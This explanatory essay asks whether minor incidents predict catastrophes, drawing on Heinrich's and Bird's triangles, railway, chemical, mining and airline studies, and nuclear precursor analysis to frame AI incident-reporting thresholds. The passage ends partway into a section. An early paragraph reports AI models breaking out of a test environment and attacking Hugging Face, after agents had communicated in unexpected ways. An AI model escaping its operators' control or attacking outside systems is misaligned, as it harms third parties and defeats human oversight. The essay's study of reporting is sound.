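# Do minor AI incidents predict catastrophic ones, and what should reporting thresholds be?

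## What incidents, near misses and precursors are, and what the accident triangle claims

Incident reporting is the practice of telling a regulator, or another body that can act on the information, that a hazardous system has failed or nearly failed. Civil aviation and the chemical industry have long run reporting schemes, and *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) lists rail transport and parts of health care among the later adopters. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are newer still to the practice. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain events, and whoever drafts such a law has to decide which events to include.

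The obvious reporting rule covers only events that did serious harm. Such harm is fairly easy to recognise and the rule produces few reports, but nobody has to report anything until the harm is done. How much that matters depends on whether small events predict large ones. If the failures behind a catastrophe tend to appear earlier in a milder form, a regulator who hears of the mild cases has a chance to prevent the severe one. If catastrophes have different causes, reports of minor trouble mostly use up money and attention.

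In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI models built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of the computing environment meant to hold them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and many people called it a "warning shot". OpenAI says in its technical report on the case that agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May. A reporting rule that counted only deaths, injuries and major damage would have missed the messages in May and might have missed the breach in July. Calling either event a warning assumes that such events are connected with AI catastrophes, and that assumption needs an argument. The oldest argument for it comes from factory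 safety.

### Incidents, barriers and precursors

An *incident* is an unplanned event in which a system caused harm or could have caused it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used for AI, some of which are narrower. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm. Studying whether small events predict large ones requires the wider definition, because the narrower one excludes much of the evidence.

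A *minor accident* is an incident that does a little harm, such as a bruise or a dented pipe. A *near miss* is an incident that does no harm, or almost none, because of luck or because a safeguard held. A *barrier* is any safeguard, technical or human, that stands between a failure and its worst outcome. A *precursor* is an event that completes part of a known path to a catastrophe by getting past one or more of its barriers.

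A routine job at a fuel depot shows how incidents, near misses and precursors differ. A driver pumps petrol from a lorry into a storage tank. The disaster everyone there worries about is an overfilled tank whose vapour catches fire. Three barriers guard against it: a gauge the driver watches, a switch that stops the pump when the tank is nearly full, and a wall that keeps a spill from spreading.

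Whether an event is a precursor depends on which disaster is in question. On Monday the driver trips over the hose and bruises a knee. This is a minor accident but not a precursor to the fire, because every barrier against the fire is still in place. On Tuesday the gauge sticks and the driver goes on pumping, but the switch stops the pump before any petrol escapes. This is a near miss, and it is also a precursor, because one of the three barriers failed. On Wednesday the gauge sticks again and the switch fails too, so petrol runs down into the walled area and stings the driver's eyes before somebody shuts off the pump. The harm is about as bad as Monday's, but the event is a much worse precursor than Tuesday's because only the wall is left. On Thursday a spanner falls from a ladder and lands a metre from a fitter. This near miss has no bearing on the tank, though it may well be a precursor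 to a fatal head injury.

Events can be ranked by the harm they did or by how far they went towards a disaster, measured by the barriers lost, and the two rankings differ for the same week. Wednesday ranks high on both, Monday only on harm, and Tuesday only on barriers lost. The best-known diagram in industrial safety ranks events only by harm.

### The triangles of Heinrich and Bird

The picture goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich complained that insurers' codes for the "cause" of an accident named machines. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and got hurt, the record would list metal-working machines, lathes and gears, but not the disregarded instruction. Heinrich wanted investigators to distinguish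 the cause, the accident and the injury. For example, a worker's unsafe act is the cause, the resulting collision with a fixed object is the accident, and the broken arm is the injury.

Heinrich held that chance largely decides how badly an accident hurts someone. If so, an investigator can learn as much from a collision that injures no one as from one that breaks an arm, and harmless collisions are much more common.

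In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931, Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. These figures form a triangle when stacked with the major injury at the top.

The phrase "major injury" misleads modern readers because Heinrich defined it broadly. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, quotes the definitions. A major injury was any case that went to an insurance carrier or to the state compensation commissioner. A minor injury was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. A no-injury accident was an unplanned movement of a person, object, ray or substance, such as a slip or a flying object, that might have hurt someone or damaged property. The top tier of the triangle therefore includes many injuries that people would not now call catastrophic, and Heinrich noted that the great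 majority were neither deaths nor fractures. Manuele mentions a safety director who thought that a year with one death and 30 injuries with days off work had confirmed the ratio, although all 31 cases belong in the top tier by Heinrich's definitions.

Nobody can now check where the 300, the 29 and the 1 came from. Manuele asked Dan Petersen, co-author of the book's fifth edition, whether he and his colleague had found Heinrich's research, and Petersen answered that they had had to rely on the earlier editions. The first three editions mention only "a most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth, published in 1959, 28 years after the ratio first appeared, replaces that phrase with a study of over 5,000 cases. The book also cites a larger set of 75,000 files, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records, but Heinrich used those to support a different claim,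 that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) notes that it is not even clear whether the data behind the triangle described one workplace or a whole industry.

Manuele suspects that no such database ever existed. If 5,000 cases fit the triangle's proportions, more than 4,500 of them hurt nobody, and firms rarely record accidents of that kind. This is strong evidence against Heinrich having taken the ratio from existing records. It is weaker evidence against a special study, which is what Heinrich says he made, though without the files the difference hardly matters. Heinrich was also less attached to the number than many who later used it. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blog essay on the 1941 edition, notes that Heinrich doubts there whether anyone will ever know the exact number of no-injury accidents, and that a quite different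 ratio, 1:82:2553, appears about twenty pages later.

Frank Bird's triangle is based on better-documented data. Bird, who had been director of safety at the Lukens Steel Company, moved in 1968 to the Insurance Company of North America, where he led a study of 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies. Germain and Clark (2007), in a tribute to their colleague, add that the companies came from 21 industrial groups and that their 1.75 million employees worked more than 3 billion hours in the period. For every serious or disabling injury, Bird gave 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage, a ratio of 1:10:30:600. The bottom tier is again the least reliable, because Germain and Clark do not explain how Bird arrived at the 600, and Manuele's remark about missing files applies to harmless incidents in any decade.

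### Three claims in one picture

People who appeal to the triangle usually mean one of three claims and often switch between them without noticing, so it helps to name each one.

The *ratio claim* is that minor events outnumber major ones in a stable proportion. Few dispute that minor events are more common, but Bird's own work casts doubt on the stability of the ratio. Before his large study, he examined 90,000 incidents at Lukens Steel from 1959 to 1965 and found 100 minor injuries and 500 property-damage accidents for each disabling injury. The later study found 10 and 30. Since the count of minor injuries differs tenfold between one steel company and a pool of 297 firms, the ratio seems to depend on the kind of work and on where the person counting draws the lines between tiers. Even a perfectly stable ratio would not establish a causal link between minor and major events. If an office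 recorded thirty paper cuts for every heart attack, year after year, preventing the cuts would still not prevent heart attacks.

The *cause claim* is that near misses, minor accidents and major accidents have the same pattern of causes. Safety researchers call it the common cause hypothesis. (Engineers use "common-cause failure" to mean several barriers failing together for one reason.) The claim must be true at least of the events that a scheme for reporting small events collects, because an investigator can learn about a disaster from a near miss only if the two come about in much the same way. Some studies of accident records have supported the claim, and others have rejected it.

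The *prevention claim* is that cutting the number of minor events cuts the number of major ones roughly in proportion. Managers act on this claim, which is also the most demanding of the three because it can fail even when minor and major events have the same causes. Suppose a wet floor causes both bruised knees and broken hips. Mopping the floor will reduce both injuries, but knee pads will reduce only the bruises. A bonus for low injury figures may reduce only the number of bruises people report.

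The ratio claim and the prevention claim often appear together with no argument connecting them. A US Air Force graphic, Arnold Air Force Base's *Too many incidents*, turns Heinrich's 300 no-injury accidents into near misses, states that 29 minor injuries "will occur" for every 300 of them, and describes the triangle's purpose as showing that work on near misses prevents injuries. Inferring the second claim from the first can hinder efforts to prevent deaths. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Taubitz, a former global safety director of General Motors, who noticed in the late 1980s that the exposures behind deaths had nothing to do with sprains and strains. When Taubitz and his colleagues took this to senior management, they found the triangle "a huge barrier", because their superiors believed that deaths would more or less disappear once minor injuries came close to zero.

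Heinrich's own description of the 330 accidents changed over time. In a chart in the 1931 edition, they "all have the same cause". In the 1941 edition Heinrich dropped that sentence and described the accidents as "similar" and "of the same kind". In 1950 he narrowed the group again, to accidents "of the same kind and involving the same person". Manuele takes these unexplained changes as a sign that the descriptions had no solid basis, since one set of data could not support all three. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* takes "similar" to be the key word in the passage, and argues that a reader who keeps it in mind will hardly expect fewer slips and trips to prevent a refinery explosion. Busch's (2019) thesis, *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, likewise finds that a recent school of safety writers attributes claims to Heinrich that his texts do not support.

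Both sides seem partly right. Manuele is right about the number, which deserves no weight. Heinrich's defenders are right that his text restricts the claim to similar accidents, and that this restriction is the valuable part. But Heinrich did not always keep to it. Manuele also quotes a passage in which Heinrich says that harmless accidents and major injuries usually share their main causes, which a reader could reasonably take to cover accidents in general.

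The triangle makes sense when the accidents are similar. All three of its claims are roughly true in an example from the Open University's *Accident triangle*, a page of teaching material, in which nobody removes a trip hazard. Many people stumble over it, a few get bruises or a sprain, and one falls and breaks a limb. The hazard and the way people get hurt are the same each time, and luck determines how serious the injury is, so removing the hazard prevents both the stumbles and the fracture.

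They are true with that hazard's ratio, however, and other hazards have different ratios. Manuele imagines a construction worker on the tenth floor who steps backwards into an unguarded opening. By Heinrich's figures, this worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping uninjured.

### Slips and pressure releases

An invented example shows the effect of adding unlike events together. A chemical company records slips and pressure releases over several years. A pressure release is an escape of gas or liquid from a pressurized pipe or vessel.

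| Kind of event | Minor events | Deaths | Minor events per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Pressure releases | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Both together | 10,100 | 6 | 1,683 |

Suppose the prevention claim holds within each kind of event, so that halving minor slips also halves the expected deaths from slips, and likewise for pressure releases. If the company halves slips, minor events fall by 5,000 out of 10,100 (49.5%) and expected deaths fall by 0.5 out of 6 (8.3%). If it halves pressure releases instead, minor events fall by only 50 out of 10,100 (0.5%), but expected deaths fall by 2.5 out of 6 (41.7%).

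A manager who watched only the total number of minor events would think the campaign against slips was a great success and would probably not notice the campaign against releases. If the manager also trusted the pooled ratio of one death per 1,683 minor events, they would conclude that the fall of 5,000 minor events had saved three lives, when the true figure is half a life.

Let *m* be the share of all minor events that belong to one kind, and *d* the share of all deaths that belong to it. Cutting events of that kind by a fraction *f* lowers total minor events by *f* × *m* and total deaths by *f* × *d*. The two totals fall by the same percentage only if *m* and *d* are equal. For slips, *m* is 99% and *d* is 17%, and for releases, *m* is 1% and *d* is 83%. The prevention claim can therefore hold for slips and releases separately and still fail badly for the company as a whole.

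The figures in the table are made up, but real records can show the same pattern. In 13 years of data from more than 27,000 US mines, Moore and colleagues attribute about 35% of recordable injuries to handling materials, which is not among the ten leading causes of death. Powered haulage, which covers vehicles and conveyors, is the leading cause of death, at 29%, but accounts for less than 6% of recordable injuries.

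Small events can still be useful evidence, but their kind matters more than their number. In the example, one minor release is associated with as many expected deaths as 500 minor slips, so the hundred releases are well worth investigating even though they are few. A regulator who could ask the company for only a hundred reports should ask for the releases.

The chemical company can use its record of deaths to work out which kind of event to worry about. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping its operator's control, so anyone writing a reporting rule for AI has no such record and must sort events in some other way. Existing rules and proposals sort them either by the harm an event did or by the barrier it defeated.

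A *severity threshold* makes an event reportable only if it has led to harm of a stated kind or size, as the EU AI Act does for "serious incidents". *Precursor-based reporting* makes an event reportable based on the barrier it defeated, whatever the harm, so an AI system's escape from its test environment would count even if it damaged nothing outside. At the fuel depot, a severity threshold of any injury would cover Monday's bruised knee but not Tuesday's stuck gauge, and precursor-based reporting aimed at tank fires would do the reverse.

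## Whether minor and major industrial accidents share causes

Researchers have tested the common cause hypothesis, that near misses and accidents have the same pattern of causes, on railways, airlines, chemical plants and mines. Their results seem to contradict one another, largely because the studies compared different things.

### What would count against the hypothesis

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) put the hypothesis in a testable form. An investigator sorts the causes of many events into fixed categories, such as fatigue or maintenance, then calculates each category's share of all causes, separately for near misses and serious accidents. If the hypothesis is true, the two sets of shares will differ only by chance. If fatigue makes up 5% of the causes of near misses and 20% of the causes of fatal accidents, the hypothesis is false, at least for fatigue.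 A serious accident may still have more causes than a near miss, since only the proportions have to match.

By this standard, much of the evidence people cite is irrelevant. Wright reviewed eight earlier studies, including one of Wright's own, and judged that four had mistaken something else for a comparison of causes. Saloniemi and Oksanen, for example, found that the death rate in Finnish construction rose after the volume of building fell, and inferred that fatal accidents have distinct causes. But a change in the death rate does not show what caused any of the accidents. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery made a similar mistake but reached the opposite conclusion. They compared 6,435 minor and 408 major injuries from Shell's site at Deer Park, Texas. Workers had been handling materials before 21% of the minor injuries and 26% of the major ones, and other activities matched about as well. They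 took this as support for identical causes, but they had compared what workers were doing when they were injured rather than what went wrong.

Heinrich compared the causes of accidents of different severity, which is the right kind of evidence for this question. According to Wright, the 1931 edition of Heinrich's book analyses 50,000 accidents and finds that faulty instruction, inattention and the other causes account for similar shares of major injuries, minor injuries and accidents with no injury. But Heinrich allowed each accident only one cause, and he seems to have assigned all 50,000 himself. Later editions omit the analysis without explanation.

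Other researchers have compared plants, mines or airlines instead of individual events, asking whether those with the most minor incidents also have the most disasters. The answer would be useful to regulators, but it bears only indirectly on the common cause hypothesis. A badly run mine may have more sprained wrists and more roof collapses than a well-run one, even if the sprains and the collapses have quite different causes. Conversely, minor and major accidents could have identical causes while site records showed no connection, because some sites record every minor injury and others don't.

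### Comparing the causes of events

Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British train operating company. Seventeen had killed or injured somebody, 25 had damaged property and 198 were near misses. Wright extracted 750 causes from the reports and sorted them under 21 headings, which ranged from equipment failure and lapses of attention to staffing and company culture. For 16 headings, the share of causes did not differ significantly between the three levels of severity. Two more headings came up too rarely to test or not at all. The shares did differ for the remaining three, which were training, procedures and "knowledge based errors", the mistakes people make when reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. Wright concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

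Three headings out of 21 sounds like a minor exception, but the differences are large.

| Heading | Share of causes where somebody was hurt or killed | Share of causes in near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 17% | 7% |
| Knowledge-based errors | 10% | 2% |
| Training | 8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 35% | 10% |

These headings cover about a third of the causes of incidents that hurt people, but only a tenth of the causes of near misses. A safety manager who planned a year's work from near misses alone would have put training near the bottom of the list.

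The gaps in the table may instead come from the way the railway investigated the incidents, which Wright thought likely for training and procedures. All 17 incidents with deaths or injuries had gone to a formal inquiry, where a panel questioned witnesses and heard from experts. Only 11 of the 198 near misses had. Another 81 came from managers' shorter investigations of drivers who had passed a red signal, and 106 from confidential reports by staff, which Wright followed up with an interview but could not check with witnesses. Managers are used to thinking about training and procedures, and a failure of procedure is easy to remedy on paper, so an inquiry run by managers will tend to find such failures. Drivers who make a knowledge-based error may never realise it and so cannot report it. Nobody can settle from Wright's data whether the gaps reflect the accidents or the investigations, because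 the most serious incidents were also investigated most deeply.

The lack of a significant difference under 16 headings supports the hypothesis only if the test would probably have detected a real difference. That is doubtful here, because the 17 incidents with deaths or injuries supplied just 78 causes, fewer than four per heading on average. Suppose that some failure makes up 5% of the causes of near misses and 10% of the causes of deaths and injuries. It would be expected to appear about eight times among the 78 causes, compared with about four times if its share were 5%, and chance can easily hide a difference of that size.

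Wright ran many tests, so each had to meet a stricter standard than usual to limit false differences arising by chance. For the largest group of headings, the standard was a p-value below 0.00625, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 160 tries. By a rough calculation, a direct comparison of the 78 causes with the 572 from near misses would detect the doubling at that standard only about one time in four. Coding errors make real differences even harder to detect. When two people coded the same 14 incidents, they agreed on 29 causes and disagreed on eight.

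*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) tested the hypothesis again on Dutch railways, this time with a single type of event, a train running past a red signal (a "signal passed at danger", or SPAD). The accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes.

Keeping to one type makes this result more believable, for a reason Wright gives in the thesis. How bad the outcome could be when a train passes a red signal depends largely on where the signal stands. A driver can make the same lapse where the track layout rules out a collision or where a second train may be crossing. But accidents of this type are rare. Of the 88 red-signal investigations in Wright's British data, seven involved damage and none an injury, so anyone who runs such a test will usually have very few accidents to compare with the near misses.

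Salminen and colleagues, whose study Wright also reviews, rejected the hypothesis. They compared 20 fatal accidents in southern Finland with 79 other serious ones and found that the distribution of 14 factors differed between the two groups. Organisational factors made up 11% of the factors in the fatal accidents and 7% in the others, while the victim's work habits made up 11% and 17%. Most of the other factors differed by no more than three or four percentage points. Wright objects that the "serious" group included some events that had only threatened serious harm, and that Salminen and colleagues did not test the factors individually. Both objections are fair, and 20 fatal accidents would be too few to settle the question anyway.

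In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) analysed 16 reports on serious near misses by French civil aviation investigators. They used AcciMap, a method for charting the factors behind an event at several levels, from the people on the spot up to managers and regulators. They charted both the factors that pushed each flight towards an accident and the factors that protected it. On average, the two kinds were about equally numerous and sat at similar levels, which the researchers count as support for the common cause hypothesis.

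It is hard to see why it should be, since all 16 events were near misses, and the comparison is between what went wrong and what went right in them, not between near misses and accidents. More interestingly, they suggest that accidents, near misses and normal work may differ in the direction of the relationships between protective and contributory factors. If so, an accident and a near miss could have identical lists of causes and still differ in this most important respect, and a comparison of lists, such as Wright's, would miss the difference.

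### Comparing the safety records of sites

Many safety professionals believe that a well-managed plant is good at preventing both cut fingers and explosions. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, tested this on 1,086 American facilities that handled dangerous chemicals. For 1996 to 2000, they matched the injuries and illnesses each facility reported to the federal workplace safety regulator with the chemical accidents it reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

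Fifty-three facilities had had an accident that caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. Surprisingly, their raw injury rate was 24% lower than that of the other facilities, at 2.62 a year per 100 full-time workers against 3.46. The kind of work explains the difference. Poultry processors had many injuries but scored low on chemical hazard, while petrochemical plants had few injuries but scored high.

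Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score, the sum of log₂(*q*/*T*) over all listed chemicals, where *q* is the largest quantity of the chemical on site and *T* is the quantity at which the EPA's rules begin to apply. Doubling the stock of one chemical adds one point. Among facilities with similar scores, the inverse relation disappeared, but there was no significant positive relation either (p = 0.14 for accidents that injured people and p = 0.091 for the group with evacuations, damage and deaths). Facilities with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers seemed to have more chemical accidents that injured people, though this could have been chance.

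The numbers are small here too. Only 95 of the facilities had had a chemical accident that injured someone, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between such accidents and everyday injuries. Elliott and colleagues found no support for the idea that a good injury record is sufficient for a low risk of major accidents, and limited support for the idea that it is necessary. Inspectors may therefore have good reason to visit a plant with a terrible injury record, but they can't conclude from an excellent record that a plant is safe from explosions.

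In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then reviewed safety at all five of BP's US refineries. In a passage that Elliott and colleagues quote, the Baker Panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly improved it, but had not emphasised process safety. The panel also found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were acceptably safe, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

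*Personal safety* means protecting individual workers from everyday harm such as falls, cuts and strains. *Process safety* means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at the plant. They require different measures. A handrail prevents falls but does nothing about the pressure in a vessel, which needs a relief valve. Wright mentions unpublished work by the safety researcher Andrew Hale on a Dutch chemical plant, where almost all the injuries that led to time off happened away from the chemical process, for instance on the stairs. Wright also describes a 1993 study by Tinline and a co-author, which found little or no correlation in chemical plants between such injuries and escapes of dangerous material.

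A low injury rate may even do harm if managers rely on it. Elliott and colleagues quote Hopkins, who wrote about the explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, another site with an otherwise excellent safety record. Hopkins argues that firms look after what they measure and neglect the rest. Firms also have a financial reason to focus on injuries, since fewer injuries soon lower compensation costs, whereas the savings from preventing an explosion are hard to see. The two disasters show that a plant can have a good injury record and still seriously neglect process safety. They cannot show how common this is, because nobody holds an inquiry into plants that had equally good injury records and did not explode.

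Airlines seem at first to provide even clearer evidence against the hypothesis. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared the major US jet airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. For each airline, it measured the rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures and the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. To calculate that chance, Barnett and Wang added up the fraction of passengers killed in each accident and divided by the number of flights. If airlines with more non-fatal events were more dangerous, the two measures would be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents without deaths, so airlines with more of these events had, if anything, a lower death risk. Barnett and Wang concluded that data on non-fatal events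 do not help in measuring an airline's current safety.

Another part of the same article undermines this argument. Between 1987 and 1996 the large established US airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers, and Barnett and Wang calculate that luck could account for the differences between the airlines. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others in those years, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If an airline's death figures for a few years are mostly luck, even a perfect measure of how dangerous the airline is won't reliably correlate with them. The negative correlations could therefore have arisen whether or not incidents warn of crashes.

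Barnett and Wang's second argument does not depend on distinguishing between airlines. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. This is evidence against using the number of reports as a measure of danger. It is weaker evidence against the common cause hypothesis, since airlines that become more willing to report will file more reports without having more incidents.

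Yorio and Moore (2018), of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had data on far more deaths in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. They tested whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each extra event multiplies the odds of a fatal year by 1.10, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference.

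| Events in the previous year | Number | Odds ratio, taken alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injuries with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injuries | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable events without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

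Each kind of event predicted deaths when considered alone, but large mines have more events of every kind, including deaths. Once Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other kinds of events, the two middle categories, which hold most of the records, no longer predicted deaths. The regulator's categories also don't form a triangle, in which the odds ratio would fall with each step down in severity. Injuries with no lost workdays had a higher odds ratio than injuries with lost workdays.

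Yorio and Moore then sorted the mines by the total number of lost and restricted days, and the triangle appeared. Compared with mines that had no such days, the odds of a death in the following year were 2.6 times as high after 1 to 16 days, 6.3 times after 17 to 100 and 17 times after more than 100. After adjusting for hours worked, the odds in the first group were no longer significantly different from those in mines with no such days, and the other two ratios fell to 1.75 and 2.7. Yorio and Moore had tried various groupings and kept the ones that marked clear changes in the effect, which tends to produce tidy steps. That choice does not explain away the link between many lost days and later deaths, but it makes the stepwise rise less impressive.

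Yorio and Moore also estimate that about 83 events without injury raise the risk of a death as much as one disabling injury does. But odds ratios multiply, so the correct figure from the same numbers is about 25 (1.08^25 is roughly 6.8). With the ratios in the last column, it is about 16. The figure varies too much with the choice of model to be a law of accidents, and Yorio and Moore also reject any fixed ratio.

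They conclude that mines which reduce their smaller events can expect fewer deaths, by an unknown amount. The data don't establish this, because they show only that some small events predict deaths, not that preventing those events would prevent deaths. The models also adjust for the hours worked at a mine but not for the kind of mine. Nearly half were sand and gravel mines and about a fifth were coal mines. If some kinds of mining produce more small events and more deaths, the two will be correlated regardless of how well the mines are managed. Differences in hazard made injuries and disasters look inversely related in the chemical industry, and they may have created part of the positive relation in mining.

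### Comparing like with like

Most of the evidence against the hypothesis comes from studies that add all minor events together. Its defenders can fairly reply that a poultry worker's sore wrist is no reason to expect an ammonia leak. In the version Wright attributes to Hale, each type of accident has its own pyramid. Each type begins with small deviations, and most are corrected by someone or stopped by a barrier, but a few lead to serious harm. Only near misses that could have led to such harm should share causes with disasters.

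A study of blood transfusion fits this version. Wright reports that Kaplan, Battles and Mercer compared the causes of near misses and actual events among 371 reports, grading each near miss by the harm it could have done. The causes did not differ significantly where the actual or possible harm ranged from temporary injury to death, but they did where no ill effects were expected. The researchers called a difference significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. This strict threshold made it easy to find no significant difference, so the study is only suggestive.

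The mining data also suggest that the type of event may matter more than the harm it happened to do. Reportable events without injury were the least harmful category in the table, yet they predicted deaths after Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, while nearly 150,000 ordinary injuries did not. About three quarters of these events were unplanned falls of rock from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed somebody. But surface mines such as gravel pits have no roof to fall, so the reports may partly just identify which mines are underground. A fairer test would compare underground mines with one another.

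Restricting the hypothesis to events of the same type also makes it harder to refute. Wright points out that Hale does not specify what makes two sequences similar, which could be the same job, such as driving a train, or the same event, such as passing a red signal. If defenders can redefine the types after seeing the results, they can dismiss any counterexample as a comparison of different types. If "same type" means alike in every respect until the last moment, the hypothesis is true by definition and useless. The hypothesis is informative only if the types are defined beforehand, according to how the harm would come about.

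Within one type of event, the failures that begin a near miss are probably much the same as those that begin an accident. This is a narrower hypothesis than the one in Heinrich's chart. The two railway studies suggest it is right, though it is uncertain whether it holds for failures in training and procedures. The comparisons of site records do not count against it, because none of them kept to a single type of event. There is no good evidence that minor events in general share causes with major ones. A company's total number of minor events is a poor guide to its risk of disaster, and a low total is no reason to think the risk is low.

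Applying the narrower form still requires deciding which near misses could have ended in disaster, and people are not good at judging this. The confidential scheme that supplied 106 of Wright's near misses asked staff to rate how badly each incident might have ended, and staff rated a third of the reports as potentially fatal. Wright suspected that some reporters exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, and that others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The scheme's administrators then tried their own rating scale, but it was unreliable because the scores depended on who did the rating.

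## How nuclear safety analysts measure how close an event came to disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, calculates how an event might have ended instead of asking staff to rate it, as Wright's railway did. Since 1979, analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme have estimated the probability that an event at a power plant would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. This is a *conditional probability of catastrophe*, the chance that an event would have ended in catastrophe given the barriers that were left.

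Core damage means that the nuclear fuel overheats and breaks up. It need not hurt anyone outside the plant. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) notes that every commercial reactor in the United States is inside a containment building, which is one more barrier between the fuel and the public.

### From a report to a probability

The analysts' main tool is the *event tree*, a diagram that starts from a single mishap and forks at each barrier into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. At the fuel depot described earlier, the tree might start with a stuck gauge. The switch either stops the pump or doesn't. If it doesn't, the wall either holds the petrol or lets it spread. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of its outcome. If the switch and the wall each fail one time in a hundred, and neither failure makes the other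 more likely, a stuck gauge leads to a spreading spill one time in 10,000.

To score a real event, an analyst assigns a probability of 1 to each failure that happened and assigns each safeguard that worked its usual probability of failing. On Tuesday the gauge stuck and the switch worked. The analyst still counts the switch's usual one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, even though it worked, so Tuesday scores 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. On Wednesday the switch failed too, so its probability of failure becomes 1 and the day scores 0.01.

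Reactors need bigger event trees. According to Sattison, the programme began with standard trees for the two American reactor designs, each covering four kinds of mishap, such as a small leak of coolant or a loss of power from the grid. Analysts now use a separate computer model for each plant.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. A plant's operator submits a legally required report on an event. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory check it against a list of warning signs, such as a failed safety system, and drop about 85% of reports. An NRC analyst then makes a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions, which is often enough to dismiss an event. For the rest, the analyst changes the plant's model to reflect what broke, recalculates the probability of core damage, and considers whether the crew could have repaired the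 fault or worked around it. A second analyst checks the result, and if the event is a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

In many of these events, a safety device would not have worked if needed, but no mishap occurred. The analyst then calculates how much the outage raised the probability of core damage. Suppose a broken emergency generator doubles a plant's yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. If it stays broken for 96 days, the increase is 0.00001 × 96/365, or about 2.6 in a million. The analyst also looks for other faults at the plant in the same period, because two broken devices may be far more dangerous together than apart.

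An event counts as a precursor if the resulting probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least one in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a precursor "important" if the figure is at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress.

The lowest cut-off for a precursor is normally a one-in-a-million probability of core damage, but it can be higher when an event begins with a mishap such as a reactor shutdown. For these events, the NRC calculates the probability of core damage if that plant permanently lost its normal means of cooling, and uses that figure as the cut-off if it is above one in a million. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count, but the cut-off then varies from plant to plant. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes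 a transformer fire that shut down the Waterford reactor in March 2024. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's cut-off of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. A power loss at the South Texas plant that July was a precursor, even though its probability of core damage was lower, at 4 in a million.

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor, a generator's failure in a test at Waterford, came from an NRC inspection finding. The plant had not filed an event report on it.

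There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter infers from the lack of any rising trend that the NRC's oversight and the industry's own efforts are still effective. That may be true, but the data support it only weakly, because one more or one fewer such event would change the total a great deal, and a statistical test could easily miss a real increase.

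### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The NRC set up the programme a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months before that accident, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had gone through the same initial events.

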